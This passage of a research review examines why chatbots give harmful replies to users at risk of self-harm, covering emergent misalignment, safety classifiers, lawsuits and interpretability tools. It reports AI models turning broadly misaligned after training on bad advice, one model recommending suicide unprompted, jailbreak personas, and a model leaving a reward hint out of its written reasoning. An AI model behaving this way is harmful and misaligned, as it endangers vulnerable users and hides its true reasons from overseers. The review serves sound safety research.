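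Researchers can also move a model towards harmful behaviour directly. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, steered three small open models along several traits of harmful emotional support at once. The models gave worse replies to the crisis messages that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had collected, and in 20-turn conversations. This shows that such a shift is enough to cause harm, but not that models shift this way by themselves.

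### How bad advice in one field spreads to others

Further training can change a model's character more permanently than a conversation can. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

OpenAI followed this up in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated about 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. Training on correct answers caused no misalignment, but training on incorrect answers in any field caused a great deal. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*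 (2025), a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

The proposed explanation is that the model learned many characters in pretraining, including some who give bad advice. Strengthening one of these is an easy way to fit the new examples. But a character who gives bad advice about cars also tends to behave badly in other ways, so the model starts to behave badly in those ways too.

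Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million latents, trained on the base version of GPT-4o. They compared each latent's average activation on the 44 questions before and after the bad training, and selected the 1,000 whose activation rose most. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that did most to produce misaligned answers.

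The strongest of the ten latents was the "toxic persona", which OpenAI elsewhere calls the "misaligned persona". In pretraining text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it was most active on jailbreaks, especially those that assign the model a transgressive character. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm. Steering against the toxic persona latent reduced misalignment in the models trained on bad data, almost eliminating it for insecure code but having less effect for legal advice.

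A wider set of tests included one for harm to vulnerable users, the closest of the tests to self-harm contexts. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Version of GPT-4o | Overall | Harming vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 1 |
| Trained on incorrect advice (maths, science, health or cars) | 56 to 71 | 85 to 92 |
| Trained on insecure code | 20 | 22 |
| Steered with the toxic persona latent | 57 | 34 |
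| Steered with the "sarcasm in fiction" latent | 23 | 69 |

Training GPT-4o on wrong answers to mathematics questions was enough to make it harm vulnerable users in most of its replies. The toxic persona latent produced the most misalignment overall, but a latent for sarcastic fictional characters produced about twice as much harm to vulnerable users. A single bad character doesn't seem to explain every kind of misconduct.

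### The helpful-assistant latents

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) reports that many of the latents whose activation fell most after bad training had to do with answering questions or giving advice. The one that fell furthest, which the paper calls the "assistant persona" latent, was most active on explanatory text written for consumers and, in chats, on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Steering the misaligned models to restore this latent brought misalignment below 1 per cent, with less than 1 per cent of replies incoherent.

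In the reverse experiment, suppressing many of the most effective of these latents in the original GPT-4o did little to make it misaligned. By contrast, strengthening the toxic persona latent made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned latents drive misconduct and the assistant latents protect against it.

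For the persona hypothesis, this suggests that weakening the assistant character is often not enough to cause harm, and that something else has to take its place. The difference between angels and demons in the Assistant Axis experiments suggests the same. In a crisis conversation, the user's despair could lead the model to write as a fellow sufferer or a devoted companion instead. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by looking at which latents become more active as the assistant latents become less active.

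### Replications and an objection

Arditi and Chen partly replicated the OpenAI result in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and found latents for villains, manipulation and sarcasm. Ablating ten of them in each model substantially reduced but did not eliminate misaligned answers. Surprisingly, the same latents also became more active in models trained on good medical advice, though the increase was smaller than with bad advice.

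*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) is a larger replication. Training on bad medical, legal or security advice led four open models to give misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time. Latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation rose, while those for refusal, empathetic language, crisis response and the assistant's identity fell. The drop in crisis-response latents is especially relevant here, although the researchers measured it on general questions, not on messages from people in crisis.

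Only a fifth of the selected latents caused misalignment when used for steering, but randomly chosen latents almost never did. Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, well above the 35 per cent that bad training produced in that model.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the model's activations before training on harmful data to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that data. The closer a prompt was to the data, the worse the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern when they instead used a prompt to give the model a persona.

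The direction for misalignment also depended on the training data. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular. Ablating the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse.

This is good evidence against a wholesale change of character, but weaker evidence against a role for persona latents, since steering with them still changes behaviour in several models. Both findings could hold if training strengthens certain latents and their activity depends on how closely a prompt resembles the training data. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do about their life is asking for advice, so training on bad advice in another field may affect the answer more than training on insecure code would.

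### Whether this happens in deployed models

Developers don't knowingly train chatbots on thousands of wrong answers. They could do so by accident, but in the OpenAI experiments GPT-4o became noticeably misaligned only when about a quarter of the health examples, or about three-quarters of the code examples, were wrong. Activation of the toxic persona latent rose with as little as 5 per cent bad data, so a developer who monitored it might notice the problem early. The effect is also easy to reverse, since training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed it.

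More realistic data mostly fails to produce the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers written by people and found misalignment only when the model had also become incoherent, with little activity in the toxic persona latent. Vetter and colleagues trained open models on web documents about villains and domination, but this did not reliably make them misaligned. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did make them misaligned.

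Rewarding the wrong behaviour is perhaps a more plausible route. In the OpenAI experiments, reasoning models became misaligned when a grader rewarded incorrect advice. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests became more deceptive but scored zero on the main misalignment test. No one seems to have tested whether rewarding models for agreeing with despairing users has broader effects of this kind.

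The result most relevant to self-harm concerns a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used only for internal evaluations. It had no safety training and was rewarded for answering every request, including requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions. It gave misaligned answers to 7 per cent of the test questions. In about half of those answers, the model responded to an ordinary question about a problem in the user's life by recommending suicide and giving instructions.

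Wang and colleagues think that the compliance the model learned from explicit requests carried over to its answers to people who had made no such request. Further training on correct health advice reduced the misaligned answers to zero, but training on ordinary human-written Python code raised them to 19 per cent. As with the models Yong and Bach tested, later training with no harmful content made the model worse. OpenAI did not investigate whether this also happens in other models.

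That model shows that a side effect of training can produce unprompted and very specific harmful advice. It is a poor guide to how often commercial chatbots do this, because it lacked safety training. Standard GPT-4o almost never gave such answers in the same tests.

To find out whether a deployed chatbot failed for this reason, a developer would need to run the harmful conversation through the same version of the model, measure the relevant latents or the projection on the Assistant Axis, and compare the results with those from similar conversations that went well. The comparison is needed because any distressed user may lower the projection. OpenAI has looked for latents behind individual bad replies, and a later section covers one that it calls "provocative". Outsiders can't take these measurements on proprietary models because they have no access to the activations.

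## Causes outside the model

A developer with full access to a model's activations could still miss the cause of a harmful reply, because software around the model may have failed to stop the reply or the company's rules may have allowed it. Saltz and Leibowicz divide suicide prevention in chatbots into three layers: the model, the product that people use, and the policy that sets the rules. Missed cues, weak refusals and persona drift belong to the model layer.

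### One message through a deployed chatbot

Suppose someone tells a chatbot on Monday that they can't see a reason to go on. On Thursday they start a new conversation and ask a factual question that would worry only someone who knew what they had said on Monday.

A model has no record of earlier conversations unless the product stores information from them and supplies it. ChatGPT's safety summaries are meant to do this, but OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. A summary could have expired by the time it matters, or the model that writes the summaries might not have written one. Summaries can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that ordinary memory features can carry delusions from one conversation into the next and deepen a user's dependence on the chatbot.

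A product built on a language model can add a system prompt. If the prompt has no guidance on users at risk, the model may answer an at-risk user's question as it would anyone else's. A researcher looking at the activations might find a weak refusal signal, but the cause would be the missing guidance.

Next, a safety classifier may scan the message. Saltz and Leibowicz report that all the companies they looked at have filters that work on single messages. Such a filter would probably let Thursday's question through, because nothing in it is alarming by itself.

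Detecting a risky message helps only if the product acts on the detection, and products respond differently. As of February 2026, Google's policy was to redirect a user to crisis resources, without continuing the conversation, when a message was very likely to concern suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's classifier only adds a banner. Meta supplies a classifier, Llama Guard, and lets outside developers decide whether to block anything. If a classifier detects 95 per cent of risky messages and the product acts on 40 per cent of those detections, the product acts on only 38 per cent of risky messages, even though the classifier would score 95 per cent when tested alone.

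A product can also switch a risky conversation to a second model that handles such conversations more carefully. This helps only if the switch happens before the harmful reply and the second model receives the earlier messages.

A separate classifier may check the model's reply after it is written. OpenAI said in an August 2025 post that its output check is stricter for minors and for people who aren't logged in. A teenager who gives a false age could therefore get the weaker check used for logged-in adults, even though the model is the same.

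An output check also helps less than its average accuracy suggests if it misses the same cases as the model. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply in one of every 1,000 conversations, and the check misses one harmful reply in ten, averaged across types of conversation. If the check misses the same share in every type, a harmful reply reaches the user in one conversation in 10,000. But if most of the model's harmful replies come in conversations with indirect cues, where the check misses half of them, the rate is closer to one in 2,000.

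The last possible stage is human review. Saltz and Leibowicz write that some companies may send imminent threats to a review team, but that to their knowledge none contacts the police about self-harm or connects the user directly to a person who can help. Clinicians call this direct connection a warm handoff, and research on adolescents with depression and anxiety has found it more effective than an electronic referral. Participants in the workshop behind the primer thought that warm handoffs from chatbots were still a largely unsolved problem.

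Some of this inaction is deliberate. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that emergency intervention can be dangerous, especially for minorities at greater risk of police violence. They also said that fear of involuntary hospitalisation keeps some people from calling a helpline.

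Review on this scale would also be expensive. If 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT, and one reviewer can read 500 conversations a week, OpenAI would need 2,400 full-time reviewers just to read one conversation from each person. Many users would object to having their conversations read. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action from September 2026 alleging that outside companies already review conversations without users' consent.

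### The same questions through apps and direct access

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's replies depend on the product it is used through. The researchers sent each of the 30 questions from McBain's earlier study to each of five models, 100 times through the public web app and 100 times through the API, the connection that outside developers use. They collected all 30,000 replies in March 2026. The API requests had no system prompt. In the apps, the researchers turned off memory and personalisation where they could, so the results don't cover the memory stage.

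A language model judged whether each reply answered the question directly, and it agreed with human raters on 96 per cent of a sample. The table gives the percentage of direct answers for the three higher levels of risk, calculated from the paper's results for individual questions.

| Model | Very high: API | app | High: API | app | Medium: API | app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (ChatGPT) | 0.2 | 5.8 | 61.4 | 40.6 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
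| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2 | 0 | 95.4 | 60.6 | 95.8 | 86.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 43.0 | 2.7 | 98.8 | 17.6 | 80.0 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 | 85.2 | 81.3 | 89.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16.7 | 0.2 | 80.0 | 37.8 | 100 | 58.1 |
| All five | 24.8 | 4.6 | 80.1 | 48.4 | 87.3 | 70.9 |

Nearly all the low-risk and very-low-risk questions got a direct answer either way.

The apps were much more cautious overall than the models alone, but a good deal of their caution came from the models themselves. Outside the apps, the models withheld a direct answer to very-high-risk questions 75.2 per cent of the time, compared with 95.4 per cent in the apps. By that measure, the models account for about four-fifths of the apps' caution on these questions. For high-risk questions, the figures are 19.9 and 51.6 per cent, so the models account for only about two-fifths. Safety training seems to cover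 the most obviously dangerous questions fairly well, while the product matters more for those just below them in risk.

The averages hide large differences between questions. Claude's 48.2 per cent comes entirely from three of the six very-high-risk questions. It answered each of those three at least 90 times out of 100 through the API, but never in the app. It never answered the other three through the API or in the app.

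Gemini's app answered high-risk questions more often than its API did, which is unexpected given Google's policy of redirecting users to crisis resources. The policy may not have applied, since it depends on a filter rating the message as very likely to concern self-harm, and a question that sounds like a request for statistics might not be rated that high. ChatGPT's app also answered slightly more of the very-high-risk questions than the API did, mostly because of one question that the app answered 25 times and the API answered once. Filtering by the Microsoft service that hosted GPT-5.3 could have contributed to this difference. Cantor and colleagues describe checks for hidden filtering with Claude and Gemini, but not with GPT-5.3.

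In Grok's case, the product also seems to have caused the opposite failure, withholding helpful advice. Two of the questions were requests for advice for someone having suicidal thoughts. Grok answered them directly all 200 times through the API, but never in the app. A direct answer is usually the right one here, since it can offer crisis resources and encouragement to talk to someone. A researcher who examined only the model would see it give this help and couldn't explain why app users didn't get it.

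The study can't show which part of a product caused the difference between the apps and the API. An app may have a system prompt, classifiers, web search and different settings, and it may run a slightly different version of the model. Search alone could account for some of the gap. In two of the paper's examples of indirect replies, the chatbot only reported that its search hadn't found the answer, so the replies counted as indirect even though they weren't cautious. Among direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions, 74 per cent of those in the apps and 64 per cent of those through the API also referred the user to help.

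Cantor and colleagues note that Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts for their apps, while Meta and OpenAI do not. For the first two companies, outside researchers could therefore test whether the prompt explains the gap between a model's behavior in the app and through the API. For example, they could send Claude the same questions through the API with the published prompt added. If Claude then behaved as it does in the app, the prompt would be enough to explain the gap. If not, something else that Anthropic adds would have to explain it.

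The results matter most for products that other companies build on these models. The researchers give the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts to a character in a video game whose developer never planned for a crisis. Such products probably fall between the two columns, since most have a system prompt of some kind. Their developers rarely have the clinical advice that the large AI companies can pay for.

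### When the reply follows the rules

Safety training teaches a model to follow a set of rules, and a model that follows them perfectly can still give harmful advice if a rule is bad. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The February 2025 version lists maximising users' freedom and minimising harm among its general principles, and the two conflict on subjects such as self-harm.

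*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules in that version. They require the model not to encourage self-harm, to support users who want to discuss their mental health, and to comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content, for instance by translating or summarising text the user has supplied. They permit gore in appropriate contexts.

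Rules for model behavior can each be reasonable alone, but a single request can fall under several of them. If someone pastes in a farewell note and asks for better wording, both a rule that allows editing a user's own text and a rule about self-harm apply. A model that gives most weight to the editing rule will help, while one that gives most weight to the self-harm rule may not. Transluce found that newer models still sometimes help with such requests. Some of that could come from models faithfully following their rules in a case the rules handle badly.

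Other developers' rules also leave room for interpretation. In Saltz and Leibowicz's summary, Meta's classifier is meant to let developers block replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, and xAI prohibits Grok from promoting or facilitating harm to the user's own life, even in modes that allow explicit content. DeepSeek's terms of use don't mention self-harm. A short story can depict a suicide without endorsing it, so rules worded like these seem to permit serious fiction. But a story that disapproves of self-harm throughout can still contain enough accurate detail to enable it, and a rule that only prohibited encouragement would allow that story.

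Educational answers raise a similar difficulty. The World Health Organization's guidance on safe messaging, which Cantor and colleagues cite, advises against detailed descriptions of suicide methods and recommends pointing people to crisis resources. It allows discussion of prevention, warning signs and national statistics. The guidance is less helpful for questions that are ordinary in a public health course but whose answers could endanger someone in crisis.

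The published policies that Saltz and Leibowicz summarise barely cover harm reduction, which would mean helping someone who already self-injures to come to less harm. The closest example is OpenAI's use of grounding exercises, which help a distressed person focus on their surroundings. Without a clear rule, a model has to rely on whatever its training examples rewarded.

OpenAI's rules have changed several times since then. In October 2025, a revised Model Spec gave instructions for self-harm as an example of harm that a model can cause by doing what it is told. Under it, models should obey users and developers except in certain categories that "require refusal or safe completion". That month, OpenAI also added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests for new models. In December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged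 13 to 17. In May 2026, the company changed its policies so that warning signs earlier in a conversation would affect how the model treats a later request.

The most important change is probably the move from outright refusals to safe completions, the partial answers that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. They suit messages that combine a disclosure with a dangerous request, and they also let a novelist or a nurse get some help.

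A partial answer requires a harder judgement than a refusal, because the model has to decide both whether a request is dangerous and which details are safe for this particular person. Even a general answer may be enough to enable harm if the person already knows most of the rest. If the model misjudges which details are safe, its reply combines supportive language with harmful content, a pattern that several studies found. No published study has tested whether safe completion made such replies more common in self-harm contexts, and it may well have reduced harm overall by replacing replies that complied completely.

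Developers' own tests are poorly suited to finding a bad rule. OpenAI's evaluations for the May update measured how often the model gave "the intended safe response". If the company intends a response that clinicians would consider unsafe, the model passes by giving it. To distinguish bad rules from failures to follow them, reviewers would have to grade each harmful reply both against the written rules and on whether it was safe for the user. An unsafe reply that breaks the rules indicates a problem with training or the product, while one that follows them indicates a problem with the rules themselves. More training on the same rules would make the second kind more frequent.

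### What the lawsuits allege about safeguards

Lawsuits are one of the few sources of claims about what happened inside a company's systems during a harmful conversation. They are one-sided because plaintiffs choose which messages to quote, and courts have not yet tested most of their allegations.

In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government) reports the family's claim that the company could identify and stop dangerous conversations, redirect users to help and flag messages for human review. The family alleges that OpenAI used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and argued in court that the boy's misuse of the platform caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says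 ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

If the family's account is right, the product detected the danger but did nothing that could have ended the conversation. This could be true even though OpenAI's classifiers block some replies. A system that only checks replies would not act on what a user has disclosed over many messages, even if the user were in growing danger, as long as each reply looked acceptable.

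In another complaint, filed in May 2026, Paul Hebert alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025, according to Tech Observer. In a related claim, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account but never told the authorities, as Michigan Public (2026) reports.

State governments have concentrated on what OpenAI told the public. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. The states allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, that users can easily get around some of its guardrails, and that it released one model after another without enough testing. They also argue that sycophancy and imitated emotion serve to keep people using the product. Saltz and Leibowicz make a milder version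 of this point, that a product team's goal of keeping a conversation going can conflict with what is safest for the user.

The California cases have not produced a finding that OpenAI is liable. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible. In a separate federal case over two deaths, a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause the suit, according to Daily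 Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ruling doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

One of the October cases raises a problem other than an ignored flag. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that changed how he saw his life, and that its safeguards were insufficient for someone his age. If the conversations were as abstract as the complaint suggests, a classifier for statements of risk might have flagged little in most of them. The relevant safeguard would then have been a rule about which subjects a chatbot should pursue with a 15-year-old, and for how long.

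## Tracing one harmful reply to its cause

When a family or a court asks why a chatbot gave a particular harmful reply, the developer could try to answer in four ways. It could:

- predict the reply, by working out which messages lead to it and how often
- describe the computation inside the model that made the reply likely
- trace the reply to the training examples or rewards behind it
- identify a change that would have prevented the reply without causing new harm.

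Developers can do one of these without the others. For example, a clinicians' protocol sharply reduced small models' risky replies to disclosures, although nobody had worked out what inside the models produced those replies. A developer could also trace a fault to a particular reward but be unable to remove the fault without making the model worse at something else.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes asking why a model made a particular decision from asking how it solves a general class of problems. Families and courts are asking the first question, but most recent interpretability research addresses the second. Some of the best tools average over dozens of replies, so they explain a tendency better than a single reply.

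### Latent attribution

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the latents that cause bad replies in two OpenAI models. OpenAI's earlier persona study picked latents by how much their activation changed between two versions of a model, but a latent's activation can change a lot without affecting the reply. Latent attribution needs only one model and prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly.

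The method estimates how much less likely the bad reply would have been if a latent had stayed at its average level while the model read the prompt. An exact answer would take a separate run for every latent, and OpenAI's autoencoder has about two million. The researchers instead approximate the answer from the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in the activation:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

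Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient. The loss is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability, so a positive δ means the latent made the reply more likely.

In a toy model with two numbers per activation, take d = (0.6, 0.8), a = (5, 5) and ā = (2, 1). Then (a − ā) · d = (3, 4) · (0.6, 0.8) = 5, so the latent is well above its usual level. Suppose that the gradient for the bad reply is (−0.10, −0.05). Then g · d = −0.10, and

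δ = −(−0.10) × 5 = 0.5

Returning the latent to its average level would multiply the probability of the bad reply by about e^−0.5, or 0.61.

The researchers repeat the calculation for a good reply to the same prompt. If the gradient for that reply is (0.02, 0.01), then δ = −0.1. The difference in δ between the two replies is 0.6, so the latent raised the odds of the bad reply over the good one by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8. The researchers average these differences over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of replies, then rank the latents.

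A gradient alone could be misleading. Another latent in the same example has the direction (0.8, −0.6). Its g · d for the bad reply is −0.05, so strengthening it would make the bad reply more likely. But (3, 4) · (0.8, −0.6) = 0, which means the latent was at its average level. Its attribution is therefore zero, so by this estimate it didn't promote the reply.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to two faults. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad replies from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes wrongly validated a simulated user's beliefs. In both cases, they steered the model with each of the 100 highest-ranked latents to check its effect on the behaviour. This group contained more latents that affected the behaviour than a group of 100 chosen by change in activation, and the average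 effect was larger.

The same latent ranked first in both studies. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent, more than any other latent tested. These are probably percentage points, since the steered models did not already have the fault. The researchers named the latent "provocative". It was most active on heated political argument, and steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary replies.

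The same latent can produce both excessive agreement and hostility, which seem like opposite faults, so harmful validation may not come only from sycophancy. The latent may push replies towards dramatic language, which could make a despairing user's situation sound even more hopeless. OpenAI has not tested this, and its post does not say that any of the prompts concerned self-harm.

The formula is also inaccurate where the model's response has levelled off, because it assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the latent's actual level and its average. Suppose that the probability of a bad reply follows an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^−x), and that the latent has raised x from 0 to 5. Returning x to 0 would increase the loss by 0.69, but the formula estimates an increase of only 0.03, so it would rank a very important latent far too low. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention approximations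 that reduce this problem but take more compute.

The method is also limited by using only the activations on the prompt, which are the same for both replies in a pair. It can therefore help explain why the prompt made a bad reply likely, but not why one user received the bad reply and another the good one, because that depended on the random choice of words.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the steps between a prompt and one next token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which researchers replace parts of the model with a simpler approximation built from sparse features, which are similar to latents. The graph connects prompt tokens to these features, and the features to each other and to candidate next tokens. The weight of each connection is the source feature's activation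 multiplied by its estimated influence on the target.

Interpreting these graphs takes a lot of manual work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *ADAG* and tested their system on a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice. They built graphs directly from the model's neurons for variants of the prompt, grouped the neurons into 20 clusters, and had language models label the clusters. They then switched off or doubled individual clusters and generated 50 replies for each change.

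The unmodified model gave harmful advice in 28 per cent of replies. Switching off a cluster of 13 neurons that seemed to redirect the model towards safe advice raised the rate to 88 per cent. Doubling the activity of another cluster, which responded to a word unrelated to medicine, raised it to 90 per cent. An incidental word can apparently greatly affect how safe a reply is, which may help explain why similar questions get such different answers.

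The labels did not reliably describe what the clusters did. Harmful replies fell from 28 per cent to zero when the researchers switched off a cluster that the system had labelled as deflecting towards medication safety, although the label implied that this would make the model less safe. The interventions also had side effects. When the researchers switched off the cluster that redirected the model towards safe advice, 21 per cent of replies were incoherent, compared with 5 per cent normally.

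Each graph covers only one token, while a harmful reply may contain hundreds, so an investigator has to decide which token to examine. The obvious choice, a token in the dangerous sentence, may come too late because the reply's earlier words may have already made that sentence almost inevitable.

A clear attribution graph can also misrepresent the model, because it usually describes a simpler approximation of it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining the graph is not the same as explaining the network's computation. Their method instead splits the model's parameters into small parts and checks that the model still behaves the same when an adversary chooses which supposedly unnecessary parts to remove. So far they have applied it to a model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

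A feature that accurately detects distress could be very active in a crisis conversation and still have little effect on the reply. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

### Translating activations into English

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in English, which makes their output much easier to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One writes a short description of an activation from the model under study, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The training rewards accurate reconstruction. The autoencoders for Anthropic's Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, on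 a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

The paper includes one of the most complete published investigations of a strange reply. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, in one case in a conversation involving suicide and self-harm. In that conversation, descriptions of the model's internal activity kept mentioning Russian well before the model began to write in it. The researchers therefore suspected a particular fault in the training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the matching replies. This mismatch was probably the source of the internal activity.

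A model's mistake about the language of a message is easier to check than harmful advice, because anyone can see which language the reply is in. The descriptions also contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could only check claims about the text the model had read. A description of what the model believed about the user would be much harder to verify.

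Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training objective because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) addresses this problem by judging each claim in a description separately instead of relying on how well the whole description reconstructs the activation.

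More training doesn't reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions could reveal that a hint had misled a model or that the model had made something up. They reduced false claims and improved the method's performance on long transcripts, but longer training sometimes made the autoencoders worse at these tests.

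Conversations about self-harm can be too long to examine in full. The original method generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A conversation that deteriorates over hundreds of messages would be far longer, so the investigator would have to guess which parts to examine.

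### The model's own account

The steps a reasoning model writes may not fully explain its reply, because the model may have used information they don't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt saying that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on small details of the setup and did not appear in Anthropic's public API, but it shows that a model can leave a decisive influence out of everything it writes.

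Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer, but they do not yet have a settled way to measure this. According to *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), the result depends on the classifier that judges the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines a related problem in open-weight models, where the reasoning and the final answer diverge.

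Changing the reasoning is more informative than reading it, as Yong and Bach showed by rewriting a model's excuses for harmful requests. A developer investigating a harmful reply to someone at risk could likewise edit one reasoning step, generate the rest many times and measure whether the advice changed.

Asking the chatbot afterwards why it gave the harmful reply is less useful. It may reply that it overlooked the person's distress, but by then it has the whole transcript, including the harmful reply and perhaps the user's reaction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this point about asking a model whether it knew it was being tested. The question lets the model combine cues it had not combined when it wrote the original answer.

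### From a reply back to the training data

Researchers use training-data attribution to look for the examples that taught a model a behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines an example's influence as how much the behaviour would change if that example counted for more or less in training. Retraining a large model without each example in turn would take too much compute, so researchers estimate the effect mathematically.

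These estimates can be poor. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that recent studies found they sometimes correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove or reweight the examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick the method that supports their claim. That risk would be serious in a lawsuit because both sides have a claim to support.

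A single training example can also have several effects. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced changes in safety behaviour to pairs of training examples and found that a pair's largest effect could be on a feature that nobody meant to change. Removing an example that contributed to a harmful reply might therefore change other behaviour.

OpenAI has published one successful investigation of this kind, about a harmless habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Investigators later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of all replies but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, a rate about 78 times that of other replies.

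They then compared training replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the replies with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the personality was switched on, but the habit spread to replies without the personality. By the time the company found the cause, it had begun training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too.

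Harmful advice would be much harder to trace this way, because no single word identifies a reply that encourages someone to hurt themselves. Investigators could count mentions of goblins with a word search, and the habit was common enough to show a clear pattern. Its spread still shows that a reward for one style of conversation can change a model's replies elsewhere. A reward for being emotionally expressive in casual chat could in principle affect crisis conversations, though OpenAI has not reported such a case.

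### Users' reactions and automated audits

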